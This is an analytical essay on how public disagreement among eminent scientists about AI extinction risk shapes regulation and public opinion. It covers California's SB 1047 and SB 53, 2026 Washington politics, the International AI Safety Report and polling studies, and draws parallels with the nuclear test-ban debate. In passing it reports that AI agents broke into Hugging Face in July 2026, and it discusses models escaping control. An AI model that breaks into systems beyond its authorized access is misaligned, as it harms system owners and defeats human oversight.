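Some officials have ignored the split. Less than two weeks after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction in May 2023, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, responded by proposing steps towards governing AI internationally. He said that "these scientists and experts" had declared AI a threat to humanity's existence on a par with nuclear war. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, a historical study of AI forecasting, object that he presented the statement as the uniform assessment of experts.

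They point out that experts disagree about whether AI that matches human intelligence would be a disaster or a blessing, and about whether AI will transform society at all. Guterres's wording was a little more careful than the criticism suggests, because he referred to warnings from "the developers who designed it". Still, few listeners would have gathered that LeCun found the threat ridiculous.

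Mark Fisher and John Severini accept that officials have good reasons to defer to AI researchers, because most people understand little about how the systems work and no rule will succeed unless the companies that build them cooperate. But forecasts about AI also depend on beliefs about how technology changes over decades, and computer scientists have no special training in that. Hinton has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and his own worry to being "mildly depressed". Fisher and Severini want governments to count more kinds of people as experts. Historians could help judge how fast a new technology is likely to spread, though they could say much less about whether a particular system will escape from its test environment.

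### California's SB 1047

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, proposed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic harm from frontier AI. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down completely, according to Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*. The developer could not have released a model that carried an "unreasonable risk" of "critical harm", and would have needed a yearly audit (Fortune, 2024). Critical harm included mass casualties, large cyberattacks and serious felonies that a model committed on its own.

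Hinton and Bengio supported the bill. In August they wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, with Stuart Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, calling the bill the bare minimum for effective regulation. In Fortune (2024) Bengio described it as technically sound and "direly needed", and said he expected it to encourage safety research.

Politicians quoted Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, more than any other opponent. Her image collection, ImageNet, helped start the boom in neural networks, and journalists call her the "godmother of AI". In a commentary for Fortune, Li (2024) argued that the bill would punish developers for what other people did with their models. She also thought the shutdown rule would frighten developers away from open models, and that small companies would suffer most. Ng told Fortune that some proposals for regulating AI were sensible but this one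 was not. He and LeCun wanted governments to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had doubted for years that language models would lead to human-level AI, yet he supported the bill. He replied to Li in *Dear Fei-Fei* that the bill covered only a list of severe harms and asked developers for "reasonable safeguards", and that companies had already promised much of this at the White House and in Seoul. Amendments had also limited key requirements to models "controlled by the developer", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). The shutdown rule therefore did not cover copies that other people ran on their own computers. Li's worry about liability was more plausible, since a company that might have to pay for later misuse has a reason not to publish a model's weights.

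Politicians who opposed the bill relied heavily on Li. Eight members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom urging a veto, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *With Newsom’s veto, big tech beats democracy*, notes that the letter and Pelosi's statement both prominently cited Li's article. Lovely complains that neither mentioned Li's AI company, World Labs, which had investors to satisfy. Pelosi described Li as "viewed as California's top AI academic and researcher", presenting her choice of one expert among several who disagreed as deference to the leading authority.

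Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his message, he did not mention the disagreement among scientists, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. He objected to the bill's design. The Hill quotes his warning that a law aimed at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of how people used it.

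The first complaint was that the bill covered too little, and the second was that it covered too much. The first is a fair criticism of a general safety law, since a small model trained on biological data could help someone make a weapon. It is a weaker objection when the danger is losing control of AI, which worried Hinton and Bengio most, because the most capable models are the most likely to escape control and also the most expensive to train. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047* that the safeguards mostly amounted to having a safety policy, publishing it and following it.

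Newsom wrote that California should not settle for a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He was asking for evidence about where AI was heading, the question that divided the experts. On the day of the veto, he chose Li, Berkeley dean Jennifer Tour Chayes and former California Supreme Court judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to help lead the work (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024). He chose none of the scientists who had written to him in support of the bill.

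The group nevertheless gave those scientists part of what they wanted. In a draft report in March 2025, it argued that governments could act on some dangers before anyone had suffered from them. It pointed out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon used on society to know that it would do enormous harm. The comparison is generous to AI forecasters, who lack the kind of tested theory that let physicists calculate a bomb's effects. In its final report in June, the group recommended that companies disclose their safety practices and report incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers. It also supported evaluation by outsiders.

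Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. With the announcement, the California Governor's Office (2025) published a statement by Li, Cuéllar and Chayes calling for "thoughtful scientific review" to continue.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write one and follow it | Publish one and follow it |
| Release of a model | Forbidden if it carries an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Allowed, with a published report on the model |
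| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down models it controls | No requirement |
| Outside audit | Every year | No requirement |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. She and the legislature agreed on amendments that removed a ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk but kept a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both states kept the duty to disclose but dropped the power to block a model's release. Li opposed the first California bill and then helped to shape the second, which puts her close to Bloomfield's creative resister.

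### Washington in the autumn of 2026

The federal government had no comparable law when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to TVW, Trump had signed executive orders to limit state regulation, and his administration preferred a voluntary arrangement for intelligence agencies to examine frontier models before release. The government introduced a voluntary security review in early August, but eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) reported that its terms were still unclear and that people in the industry doubted its force.

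On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, saying that progress had become "drastically faster" since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Boston 25 News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* describes his plan. Companies would give independent evaluators offices, badges and laptops to watch safety work from the inside. The companies would then coordinate with each other, with help from the United States and other democratic governments. The last step would be to seek agreement with authoritarian governments, including China's, which Amodei admitted would be difficult.

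OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, but days before the essay appeared it called for mandatory national safety rules. Its head, Sam Altman, now agreed with Amodei, though he said pacing meant slower progress, not a halt. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed, and pointed to his proposal for an industry-funded standards body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Satya Nadella of Microsoft liked the idea of embedded evaluators but did not want a handful of companies to control the effort.

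Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, saying that every company already had the responsibility and incentive to train its models safely, and could slow down by itself. Jensen Huang of Nvidia wanted the courts to apply existing liability law before anyone wrote new rules. He also said there was a "0% chance" that the world would end in 2030, according to TimesLIVE's *Tech leaders and governments split over ‘AI doom’ fears* (2026).

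David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, told those who wanted to slow down to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic", as Huang and Isaac report in *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown*. He added that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to agree not to build it. He was right that no law prevents a company from slowing down alone, and OpenAI had briefly done so that summer. But a company that stops for long while its rivals continue loses its lead without making the world much safer, so Amodei wanted regulators to let companies coordinate.

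The people arguing in public that week were mostly company heads and political advisers. Stan (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, had arranged for scientists to brief senators of both parties in private on 16 September. The speakers were to be Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. All three take the danger of losing control of AI seriously, so Sanders had chosen speakers from one side of the debate, much as Strauss had when he chose Teller and Lawrence in 1957. Senators who wanted to hear from a sceptic had to arrange that themselves.

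Asked how long lawmakers had to act, Hinton said "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year", according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). He called the break-in a "little Chernobyl". He noted that forecasts for superintelligence had once been 30 or 50 years and that many researchers now said only a few. Those shorter forecasts are a reason to act soon, but they don't establish a one-year deadline, because they vary widely and how long Congress needs to pass a law is a political question.

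Trump had already rejected the warnings. On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", his third rejection of safety rules in three days (Scribner 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). TechSpot reported that he also called the safety concerns a "hoax". Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, told CNN that if Congress rushed into regulation "we will lose the race to China". He suggested that Congress meet with the leading AI executives instead.

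Neither man said in these statements that the scientists disagreed. They could have quoted LeCun or Ng, but their main argument was about competition, and it does not depend on the sceptics being right. Someone who shares all of Hinton's fears may still think it worse if China builds powerful AI first. Fisher and Severini observe that the belief that AI will transform society creates pressure to be first. Johnson's warning about China therefore relies on a belief he shares with Hinton and Amodei, that the technology will be enormously powerful. LeCun's doubts about language models would weaken the case for racing to build AI as well as the case for fearing it.

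The administration did not treat China only as a rival. In early October, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the United States would propose a joint system for warning of AI incidents, according to Stan (2026), *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*. He also said the companies must own the risks they create.

On 29 September Trump signed an accord with the heads of six companies. They included Altman, Amodei and Musk, who had called for a slower pace, and Huang and Zuckerberg, who had rejected a coordinated slowdown. Sundar Pichai signed for Google. They could all sign because the accord was voluntary, relied mainly on internal and external auditors, and did not settle how fast AI development should go. According to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, an Associated Press report from early December, Trump encouraged "self-policing".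 Critics cited in the report argued that companies should not supervise themselves while their models do more of the work alone and show less of their reasoning.

Congress was as divided as the industry. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause in advanced development. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session on AI, which put her at odds with Johnson. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to slow, pause or shut down dangerous systems (Mint's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns humans running out of time*). The shutdown rule in California's SB 1047 had been one of Li's main objections to that bill. Two years later the idea had support from both parties, and Lieu cited the Hugging Face break-in as an example of an imagined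 risk becoming real.

None of these bills became law before the November elections, in which the Democrats won control of Congress. Later that month Meta's Alexandr Wang issued his warning about superintelligence, and supporters of a ban responded within hours. Representative Yassamin Ansari asked how many more "engineers and scientists" at the leading companies would have to warn Congress. She called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, Common Dreams reported.

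Wang had not asked for either. He wanted the industry to take "meaningfully different actions" from its default path, without saying which, and in a second post he praised Meta for delaying a model and for its part in the September accord (TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*). Ansari was using Wang's description of the danger to support a remedy that Meta opposed. The statistician Will Fithian criticised Wang for not saying that Meta would slow down or that the government should step in.

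Sanders argued more carefully. He asked whether the country should do everything it could to prevent a loss of control of AI if "some of the world's leading scientists" were worried about it. His argument works even if other leading scientists are not worried, because a modest chance of an enormous loss can justify precautions. But it leaves open which precautions are justified, and "everything in our power" would justify almost any measure against any danger that a few eminent people take seriously. In early December he told the Senate that "many of the most knowledgeable people in the world" say people cannot control the technology.

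Congress had not agreed on a law by then. The main proposals would set federal safety standards and require incident reports and independent evaluation of frontier models. Members had not decided whether federal rules should override state laws such as SB 53, or whether the Senate needed a new committee for AI. In its own framework, published in March, the White House had asked Congress to protect children, hold down electricity prices, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI, according to the Associated Press's summary. None of these items deals with loss of control.

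### Agreement and disagreement in one document

Governments have also tried to get the experts to set out their differences. At a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, governments agreed to support an international scientific report on advanced AI, chaired by Bengio. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025. About 100 experts worked on it, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Hinton and Narayanan were both senior advisers, though they draw opposite conclusions from the uncertainty about extinction.

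The report separates what its contributors agree on from what they don't. The 2025 edition described a broad consensus that the AI of the time lacked the abilities to cause loss of control, but opinion about the next several years varied greatly. Some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it had a modest likelihood but deserved attention because the harm would be so severe. An official who quotes that passage fairly cannot claim, as Guterres seemed to, that the experts agree.

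The passage omits how many experts hold each view and how well each view fits the evidence. A minister could therefore pick whichever view suited the policy already chosen. The report also recommends no policies. It instead describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may impose rules that prove unnecessary, while those that wait for strong evidence may be too late to prevent the harm. Leaving out recommendations helped people with opposing aims work on the report, as Bethe's panel in 1958 had kept its own report unanimous by leaving open whether a test halt would benefit the country.

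Such a report also goes out of date quickly. AI agents broke into Hugging Face after the 2025 consensus about what AI could not yet do, although that incident fell far short of a permanent loss of control. The organisers published two shorter updates in late 2025 and a second full edition in February 2026. Time magazine reported that the United States had declined to back the second edition.

In September 2026, 22 authors, including Hinton, Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a joint paper on the pace of AI research. They wrote that, by some tentative extrapolations, AI could carry out research projects lasting months by the middle of 2028. That wording is cautious enough for researchers who disagree about the date to sign. Pachocki's agreement with Hinton and Bengio is less surprising than his job suggests, since he had signed the employees' letter on pacing in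 July. It shows that a leading builder of AI shares some of the worries of its best-known critics, but it doesn't help officials judge the scientists who put the risk near zero.

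## How does the public react when eminent scientists disagree?

Most voters know a dispute between scientists only from a few quotations in the news, and they cannot check who is right. Experiments and polls suggest that they seldom reach a conclusion about the science. Some become less sure that there is a problem at all when they hear that scientists are divided. Voters then decide what to support based on things they feel able to judge, such as whether they trust the people involved, what their president or party wants, and whether anyone has visibly been harmed.

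### What people do with the numbers

*Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (Aklin and Urpelainen, 2014) described an experiment with 1,000 Americans, some of whom learned how much scientists agreed about an environmental problem. Even modest dissent made people doubt that the problem existed and lowered their support for dealing with it. According to *The gateway (mis)belief model* (2025), the experiment compared 80 per cent agreement among scientists with 98 per cent. Rich and poor respondents reacted the same way.

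Support was highest among people who had heard nothing about the scientific debate. Aklin and Urpelainen concluded that the public assumes scientists are almost unanimous until told otherwise. If so, a growing consensus does not increase support unless the sceptics become almost silent.

Surveys about climate change count against this explanation. About 97 per cent of publishing climate scientists agree that people are warming the planet, but the public usually puts the figure between 57 and 67 per cent, according to *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*. So people do not assume unanimity when they are asked about it. Perhaps those who hear nothing about a debate don't think about scientists' opinions, and any mention of dissent gives them a reason to doubt. If so, mentioning a single dissenter could cause much of the doubt.

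Branden Johnson tested whether people treat the share of scientists on each side of a dispute as a vote and lean towards the larger side. He had 2,600 Americans each read a mock news article about a dispute between two groups of scientists. The article gave one of 13 splits, from 100 per cent for one position, through 50–50, to 100 per cent for the other, and covered one of eight topics, including dietary salt and dark matter.

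According to Johnson's *“Counting votes” in public responses to scientific disputes*, the number of scientists on each side had a small effect on how much agreement people saw, and a smaller one on their attitudes to the topic or to science. If people had been counting votes, their own opinions should have shifted steadily as the split changed.

About 200 people read each split, or 25 for each combination of split and topic. These samples are large enough to detect a strong overall trend, but too small to distinguish a 99–1 split from a unanimous one, the comparison closest to a single dissenter. Few readers are likely to have cared much about dark matter. Both experiments varied how many scientists dissented, not how famous they were, so neither can show whether dissent from a Nobel or Turing laureate has more effect.

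### Why people think experts disagree

How people explain a dispute may matter more than the numbers. Dieckmann, Johnson and colleagues (2015), in *Public perceptions of expert disagreement*, asked 342 Americans about 56 forecasts in seven fields, such as whether the Bengal tiger would die out within 50 years. Each person rated seven of the forecasts, judging how often experts disagreed, how competent and how biased those experts were, and how complex and random the events were.

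Dieckmann and colleagues inferred how people explain expert disagreement from the ratings that rose or fell with perceived disagreement, rather than by asking them directly. People who scored lower on tests of reasoning, and people who said they knew little about the field, saw more disagreement when they thought the experts were less competent. People who thought they knew the field well saw more disagreement when they thought money or ideology swayed the experts. Only people with higher reasoning scores linked disagreement to complexity and chance, which is how scientists themselves tend to explain it, and they suspected bias too.

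These are correlations, so they do not prove that seeing a dispute makes people blame the experts. Someone who already distrusts economists may expect them to disagree. The patterns were also weaker for some groups. Competence explained only about 11 per cent of the variation in perceived disagreement among people with lower reasoning scores, while complexity, chance and bias together explained 46 per cent among those with higher scores.

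Warnings about AI are forecasts too, so the findings may apply to them. Someone who thinks the experts are incompetent can dismiss both Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. Someone who suspects bias will ask who profits, and both sides encourage that question by accusing each other of commercial motives. Only someone who thinks the future is hard to predict has a reason to treat the disagreement as information about the risk. Dieckmann and colleagues did not test which side people then believe.

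People pay some attention to who is dissenting. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025) reports three small experiments, with 105 students, 110 people online and 105 members of the Australian public. Everyone read an article in which an expert made a scientific claim and someone else disputed it. In all three groups, readers trusted the expert more when the critic had no relevant expertise.

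Readers can dismiss a celebrity or a lobbyist for lacking expertise, but Edward Teller was an expert in physics and Yann LeCun is one in AI. A newspaper reader who sees "physicist" or "AI pioneer" would find it hard to tell whether that expertise covers leukaemia or how governments and companies will use AI.

### False balance

False balance means presenting two sides as equal when expert opinion is lopsided. Usually a well-meaning reporter who fears seeming biased gives equal space to one scientist for a claim and one against, so the audience sees an even split. A famous dissenter makes the problem worse, because editors prefer guests the audience has heard of and the same person can appear on every programme. *A dangerous balancing act* quotes the science writer Boyce Rensberger, who said that balance in science reporting means "apportioning weight according to the balance of evidence".

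In an experiment cited in *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, news reports that gave sceptics disproportionate space lowered readers' estimates of agreement among climate scientists. Campaigners can also make scientists seem more divided by publishing a list of names. The Leipzig Declaration of 1995 claimed to refute the consensus on climate change. Many of its 105 signatories worked in unrelated fields, and 12 denied having signed it, according to *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*.

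Extinction through AI is a harder case for editors because the field is divided, as AI Impacts' surveys show. An editor who invites one worried researcher and one unworried one reflects a real split, but choosing the most extreme speakers distorts it. A debate between LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who is almost certain of disaster, would leave out the half of the field whose estimates lie between 1 and 25 per cent. Viewers could conclude that they have to choose between no danger and certain extinction.

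### Telling people that scientists agree

One remedy for false balance is to tell people how many scientists hold each view. In *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015) tested messages about the climate consensus on 1,104 Americans. They call perceived scientific agreement a gateway belief because raising it also made people more likely to believe in climate change and worry about it, and these beliefs were associated with support for public action.

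Later work confirms the early steps better than the last one. Deryugina and Shurchkov (2016), in *The Effect of Information Provision on Public Consensus about Climate Change*, surveyed 1,300 Americans in 2013. A third of them read that, in a poll of climate scientists, 94 per cent were very certain that warming had begun and 88 per cent that people were speeding it up. Another third read only that an "overwhelming majority" agreed. The rest read nothing, and guessed that 72 per cent of scientists held the first view and 69 per cent the second.

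The exact figures made people more likely to believe in man-made warming but not more supportive of immediate policy decisions. People could also choose to give part of a $50 prize they might win to a group that promotes energy efficiency, and those who had seen the figures gave no more than the others. Deryugina and Shurchkov questioned 747 of the same people six months later but could not tell whether any of the effect remained.

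About 65 per cent of the people who saw the poll's figures doubted that they represented all the scientists who understood the subject, mostly because the poll covered only Americans who had published in leading journals. Deryugina and Shurchkov suspect that some of the doubters were protecting what they already believed.

*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) found similar results in an experiment with more than 10,000 people. Messages about the consensus corrected mistaken ideas about how far scientists agree and shifted personal beliefs slightly, but had no direct effect on support for public action.

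Partisanship can limit the effect of these messages, but studies differ on how. In the 27-country test, the messages worked best on people who trusted climate scientists less or held right-wing views, partly because those people had more to learn. In the American study, liberals, moderates and conservatives all changed their views by about the same amount, so the gap between them remained. Experiments by the political scientists Toby Bolsen and James Druckman found that strong partisans changed their views less. People can also accept the same fact about scientists and still disagree about a tax or a treaty.

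A contrary message can also easily cancel the effect of a message about scientific consensus. *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* describes an experiment with 2,167 people in which a message about the consensus raised people's estimates of agreement among scientists by about 20 points. The gain disappeared when people also saw a message contesting the consensus, drawn from a petition with more than 31,000 supposed signatories. Warning people in advance that some groups use such petitions to mislead them preserved part of the gain.

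This remedy would mislead people in the dispute over extinction risk, because there is no figure like 97 per cent to report. The accurate message is that the median researcher puts the risk at 10 per cent and that estimates vary enormously. Listeners could accept that and keep their opinions, whether they think 10 per cent is alarming or small.

### What Americans told pollsters about nuclear tests

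Polls on nuclear testing seem to contradict each other because they cover two different questions. The political scientist Thomas Graham collected 42 national polls, 18 state polls and one poll of elites. In *The Politics of Failure* (1989), he argues that Americans distinguished between stopping their own tests and agreeing with the Soviet Union to stop all tests. Between 1946 and 1963, an average of 60 per cent wanted testing to continue and 28 per cent opposed it, but an average of 67 per cent supported an agreement that bound both countries.

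| Date | Poll | Question (paraphrased) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1954 | Gallup | Call off the remaining hydrogen bomb tests, or go ahead? | 71% go ahead |
| 1955–56 | National Opinion Research Center | Continue hydrogen bomb tests, or stop now? | 80–84% continue |
| April 1957 | Gallup | If all other nations, including Russia, agree to stop, should the US agree too? | 64% yes, 28% no |
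| April 1958 | Gallup | Should the US stop its tests? | 28% yes, 60% no |
| September 1961 | Minnesota Poll | Support for the US decision to resume tests | 89% in favour |
| August 1963 | Gallup | Should the Senate approve the partial test ban? | 61% yes, 18% no |

In April 1954, a month after the Bikini explosion that contaminated Japanese fishermen, seven in ten Americans polled still wanted the tests to go ahead.

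Gallup asked different questions about a test ban in 1957 and 1958, so the 36-point drop between the two results is not a reliable measure of how much support fell. In 1996 the Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, a campaign group, charted them as a single series in *American Public Supports Nuclear Weapons Test Ban* and put the Soviet launch of Sputnik next to the low figure, though the document does print both questions.

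The change in wording can explain most of the fall. In one of the 1955–56 polls, 15 per cent of people wanted the United States to stop testing at once, and 80 per cent wanted it to continue. The interviewers then asked the 80 per cent whether an agreement by all countries, including Russia, to stop would be a good idea, and 62 per cent of them said yes. They made up about half of the whole sample (0.80 × 0.62), so with the original 15 per cent, 65 per cent favoured a joint ban. Both answers came from the same interview, so an event such as Sputnik could not have caused the difference.

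### Scientists, the Soviet Union or the president?

The scientists informed the public. The share of Americans who could correctly explain what fallout from a hydrogen bomb was rose from 17 per cent in March 1955 to 56 per cent in November 1961. Graham calls this the largest rise in public knowledge of any nuclear or arms-control issue he studied. In April 1957, 52 per cent of Americans thought fallout was dangerous.

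Teller's arguments also reached the public. In July 1957, a few weeks after he and Ernest Lawrence had talked to reporters about clean weapons, 49 per cent agreed that tests were necessary to develop a clean bomb, and 60 per cent agreed that they were necessary to develop peaceful nuclear power. People could worry about fallout and also believe in the clean bomb without deciding whether Teller or Linus Pauling was right.

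Few people based their view of a ban on the question that divided the two men. In polls between 1958 and 1963, only about 10 to 20 per cent of the public gave fallout as a reason for stopping tests or supporting a treaty. In November 1961, 61 per cent did not think there was yet enough radiation in the air to be dangerous. Visible harm might have changed this, but for most Americans fallout was something that happened to islanders, fishermen and towns in Utah. Testing was also a minor subject for most voters, with between 1 and 5 per cent mentioning it when pollsters asked them to name the country's most important problem or the main election issue.

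Trust in the Soviet Union mattered more. In April 1957, 87 per cent of Minnesotans thought the United States could not count on Moscow to stop testing if Washington did. In late 1961, 79 per cent of Americans thought Nikita Khrushchev was bluffing about a test ban. People who distrusted Moscow had good reason to oppose stopping alone and still support an agreement that inspectors could check, which fits the split between the two questions.

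The government's position also affected public opinion. Only one poll in these years found a majority against American tests in the atmosphere, in Minnesota in March 1960, while the government was observing the halt. Opinion swung back in favour of testing early in 1961, before the Soviet Union broke the halt. After both countries resumed testing that September, 89 per cent of Minnesotans approved of the American decision. The two resumptions came within weeks of each other, so the polls cannot show whether people were reacting to Khrushchev or to Kennedy.

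College graduates were the most likely to have read what the scientists wrote. Before 1957 they supported testing more than other Americans did, and they were especially unreceptive to the argument about fallout. When Eisenhower's policy moved towards a test ban, they became the ban's strongest supporters. Graham concludes that the educated public followed the government and did not lead anyone else.

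Party usually made little difference to public opinion on nuclear testing. The exception came in 1956, when Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president, campaigned for an end to hydrogen bomb tests and Eisenhower opposed him. Opinion then split along party lines and stayed split for about six months after the election. Voters seem to have taken sides because the candidates had, and to have lost interest once the argument was no longer between them.

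Graham had to average questions with different wordings, and some of his figures come from a single state. Polls like these also can't isolate the effect of the scientists' dispute, since everyone who answered had lived through the same crises. They do show that the two basic attitudes were much the same after a long and bitter dispute between famous physicists.

### Two audiences hear about extinction

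LeCun and Melanie Mitchell debated Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark in Toronto in June 2023 on whether AI poses an existential threat. Before the debate, about two-thirds of the audience sided with Bengio and Tegmark. A clear majority still did afterwards, but the sceptics had gained a few points, so they won under the rules of the Munk Debates, which award victory to the side that gains votes.

The two totals don't show how many people changed their minds. The result would have been the same if 20 per cent of the audience had moved towards the sceptics and 17 per cent the other way, or if 3 per cent had moved towards the sceptics and nobody else had moved. The audience had also chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and many may have arrived with firm opinions.

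The survey at Harvard in March 2026 avoided part of this problem by matching each person's answers before and after the event. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could kill everyone. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments he had collected from colleagues. About 180 people came, and 89 filled in both questionnaires. Their mean estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 35 people changed their answers, of whom 29 raised them and six lowered them.

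| Familiarity with the argument beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | none |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | none | 20% |

Newcomers changed their answers most and also became more confident in them. We would expect this if people who have heard little about a subject are open to the first expert they meet. However, the 20 per cent of self-described experts who lowered their estimates were just two people. Kestin and Soares ran the survey themselves, and everyone in the room knew what the speaker hoped they would think. There was no comparison group that heard a different talk or no talk at all.

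One scientist may persuade people while opposing scientists cancel each other out, but these two evenings are too little evidence to show it. The Toronto audience voted yes or no, while the Harvard audience chose a range of probabilities, and Kestin raised objections but did not argue for the opposite conclusion. Neither event randomly varied how much disagreement people heard, which Aklin and Urpelainen did in their study of environmental policy.

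### National polls on AI

People in national polls are less alarmed than those who attend such events, but many are still concerned. In July 2023 YouGov asked 1,001 American voters about the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which calls extinction risk from AI a global priority, and 70 per cent agreed with it. When 273 Harvard undergraduates answered the same question in 2024, about 40 per cent agreed. At the Harvard talk, 93 per cent agreed before Soares spoke.

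The 70 per cent figure needs some caution. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, commissioned the poll. People also tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, and they can agree that something should be a priority without giving anything up.

In a Gallup survey in the spring of 2025, about 80 per cent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. Roughly one in ten preferred faster development. The question covered data security as well as safety, so it does not measure fear of extinction.

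The public does not seem to copy the experts' views. The Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that 56 per cent of the AI experts it surveyed expected AI to be good for the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. But more than half of each group worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. People can want rules without knowing whether Hinton or LeCun is right, just as most Americans supported a joint test ban without settling the argument about fallout.

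These polls were all taken before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and gave the public an example of harm from AI. They also don't distinguish between unilateral and mutual restraint, the distinction that mattered most in the nuclear polls. Someone could oppose an American slowdown for fear that China would pull ahead, yet support one that bound both countries. A pollster who asks only whether "we" should slow AI down would count that person as an opponent of restraint.

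Public opinion on AI has divided less by party than opinion on climate change. In the Gallup survey, 88 per cent of Democrats and 79 per cent of Republicans chose AI safety rules over faster development, and in 2026 members of both parties sponsored bills to restrain AI. If two presidential candidates take opposite sides on AI, as Eisenhower and Stevenson did on nuclear testing in 1956, that agreement may not last through the campaign.

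## Does a split among experts stall a norm, or do other causes?

Nehru called for a halt to nuclear tests in 1954, and the first treaty limiting them came nine years later. For most of that time, American scientists contradicted each other in public. Their disagreement may have caused some of the delay, but another obstacle was that the United States and the Soviet Union were enemies who distrusted each other's proposals.

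More precisely, the claim is that governments adopt a restriction later, or in a weaker form, when scientists of comparable standing publicly contradict each other than they would if those scientists agreed. Nobody can observe what would have happened if they had agreed, so the evidence is always indirect. Disagreement is different from ignorance, because scientists can agree that they do not know something. Resistance to a restriction can also cause both the public split and the delay, because a government or company that dislikes the restriction can find scientists who oppose it and give them a platform, much as Strauss did for Teller and Lawrence in 1957.

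### How disagreement could cause delay

Disagreement among experts gives officials a respectable reason to wait. In January 1958 Eisenhower responded to the dispute by ordering studies, and in August he offered to suspend tests. The studies therefore delayed his offer by at most seven months, and he would have needed some of them even if the physicists had agreed. Officials who insist on certainty can wait indefinitely, but a study with a fixed question and a deadline delays a norm only briefly.

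A split also lets officials choose the expert they prefer. According to Brotherhood of the Bomb, Eisenhower told Strauss in August 1956 that the United States could accept a test ban, because Rabi had told him that American weapons were better than Soviet ones. But that autumn he opposed Adlai Stevenson's proposal to end hydrogen bomb tests. If an official would have chosen the same policy whatever the experts said, the preferred expert only provides a justification, and the split does not delay the norm.

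Whether a split among experts stalls a restriction depends largely on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose a restriction costs $3 billion and would certainly prevent a disaster costing $100 billion. It is worth adopting if the chance of the disaster is above 3 per cent. One expert puts the chance at 10 per cent and another at zero. An official who gives them equal weight arrives at 5 per cent and adopts the restriction. An official who expects its supporters to convince every leading expert rejects it. If the restriction cost $7 billion, both officials would reject it, although the one who averages would have adopted it on the first expert's advice alone.

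Some environmental treaties put the burden of proof on opponents of restrictions. IGSD's *How Montreal Protocol Applied Precautionary Principle* (2021) explains that under the precautionary principle, officials may act on a plausible risk of irreversible and unacceptable consequences before those consequences are proven. The principle supports limits on AI only if extinction is a plausible risk, and LeCun and Ng deny that it is.

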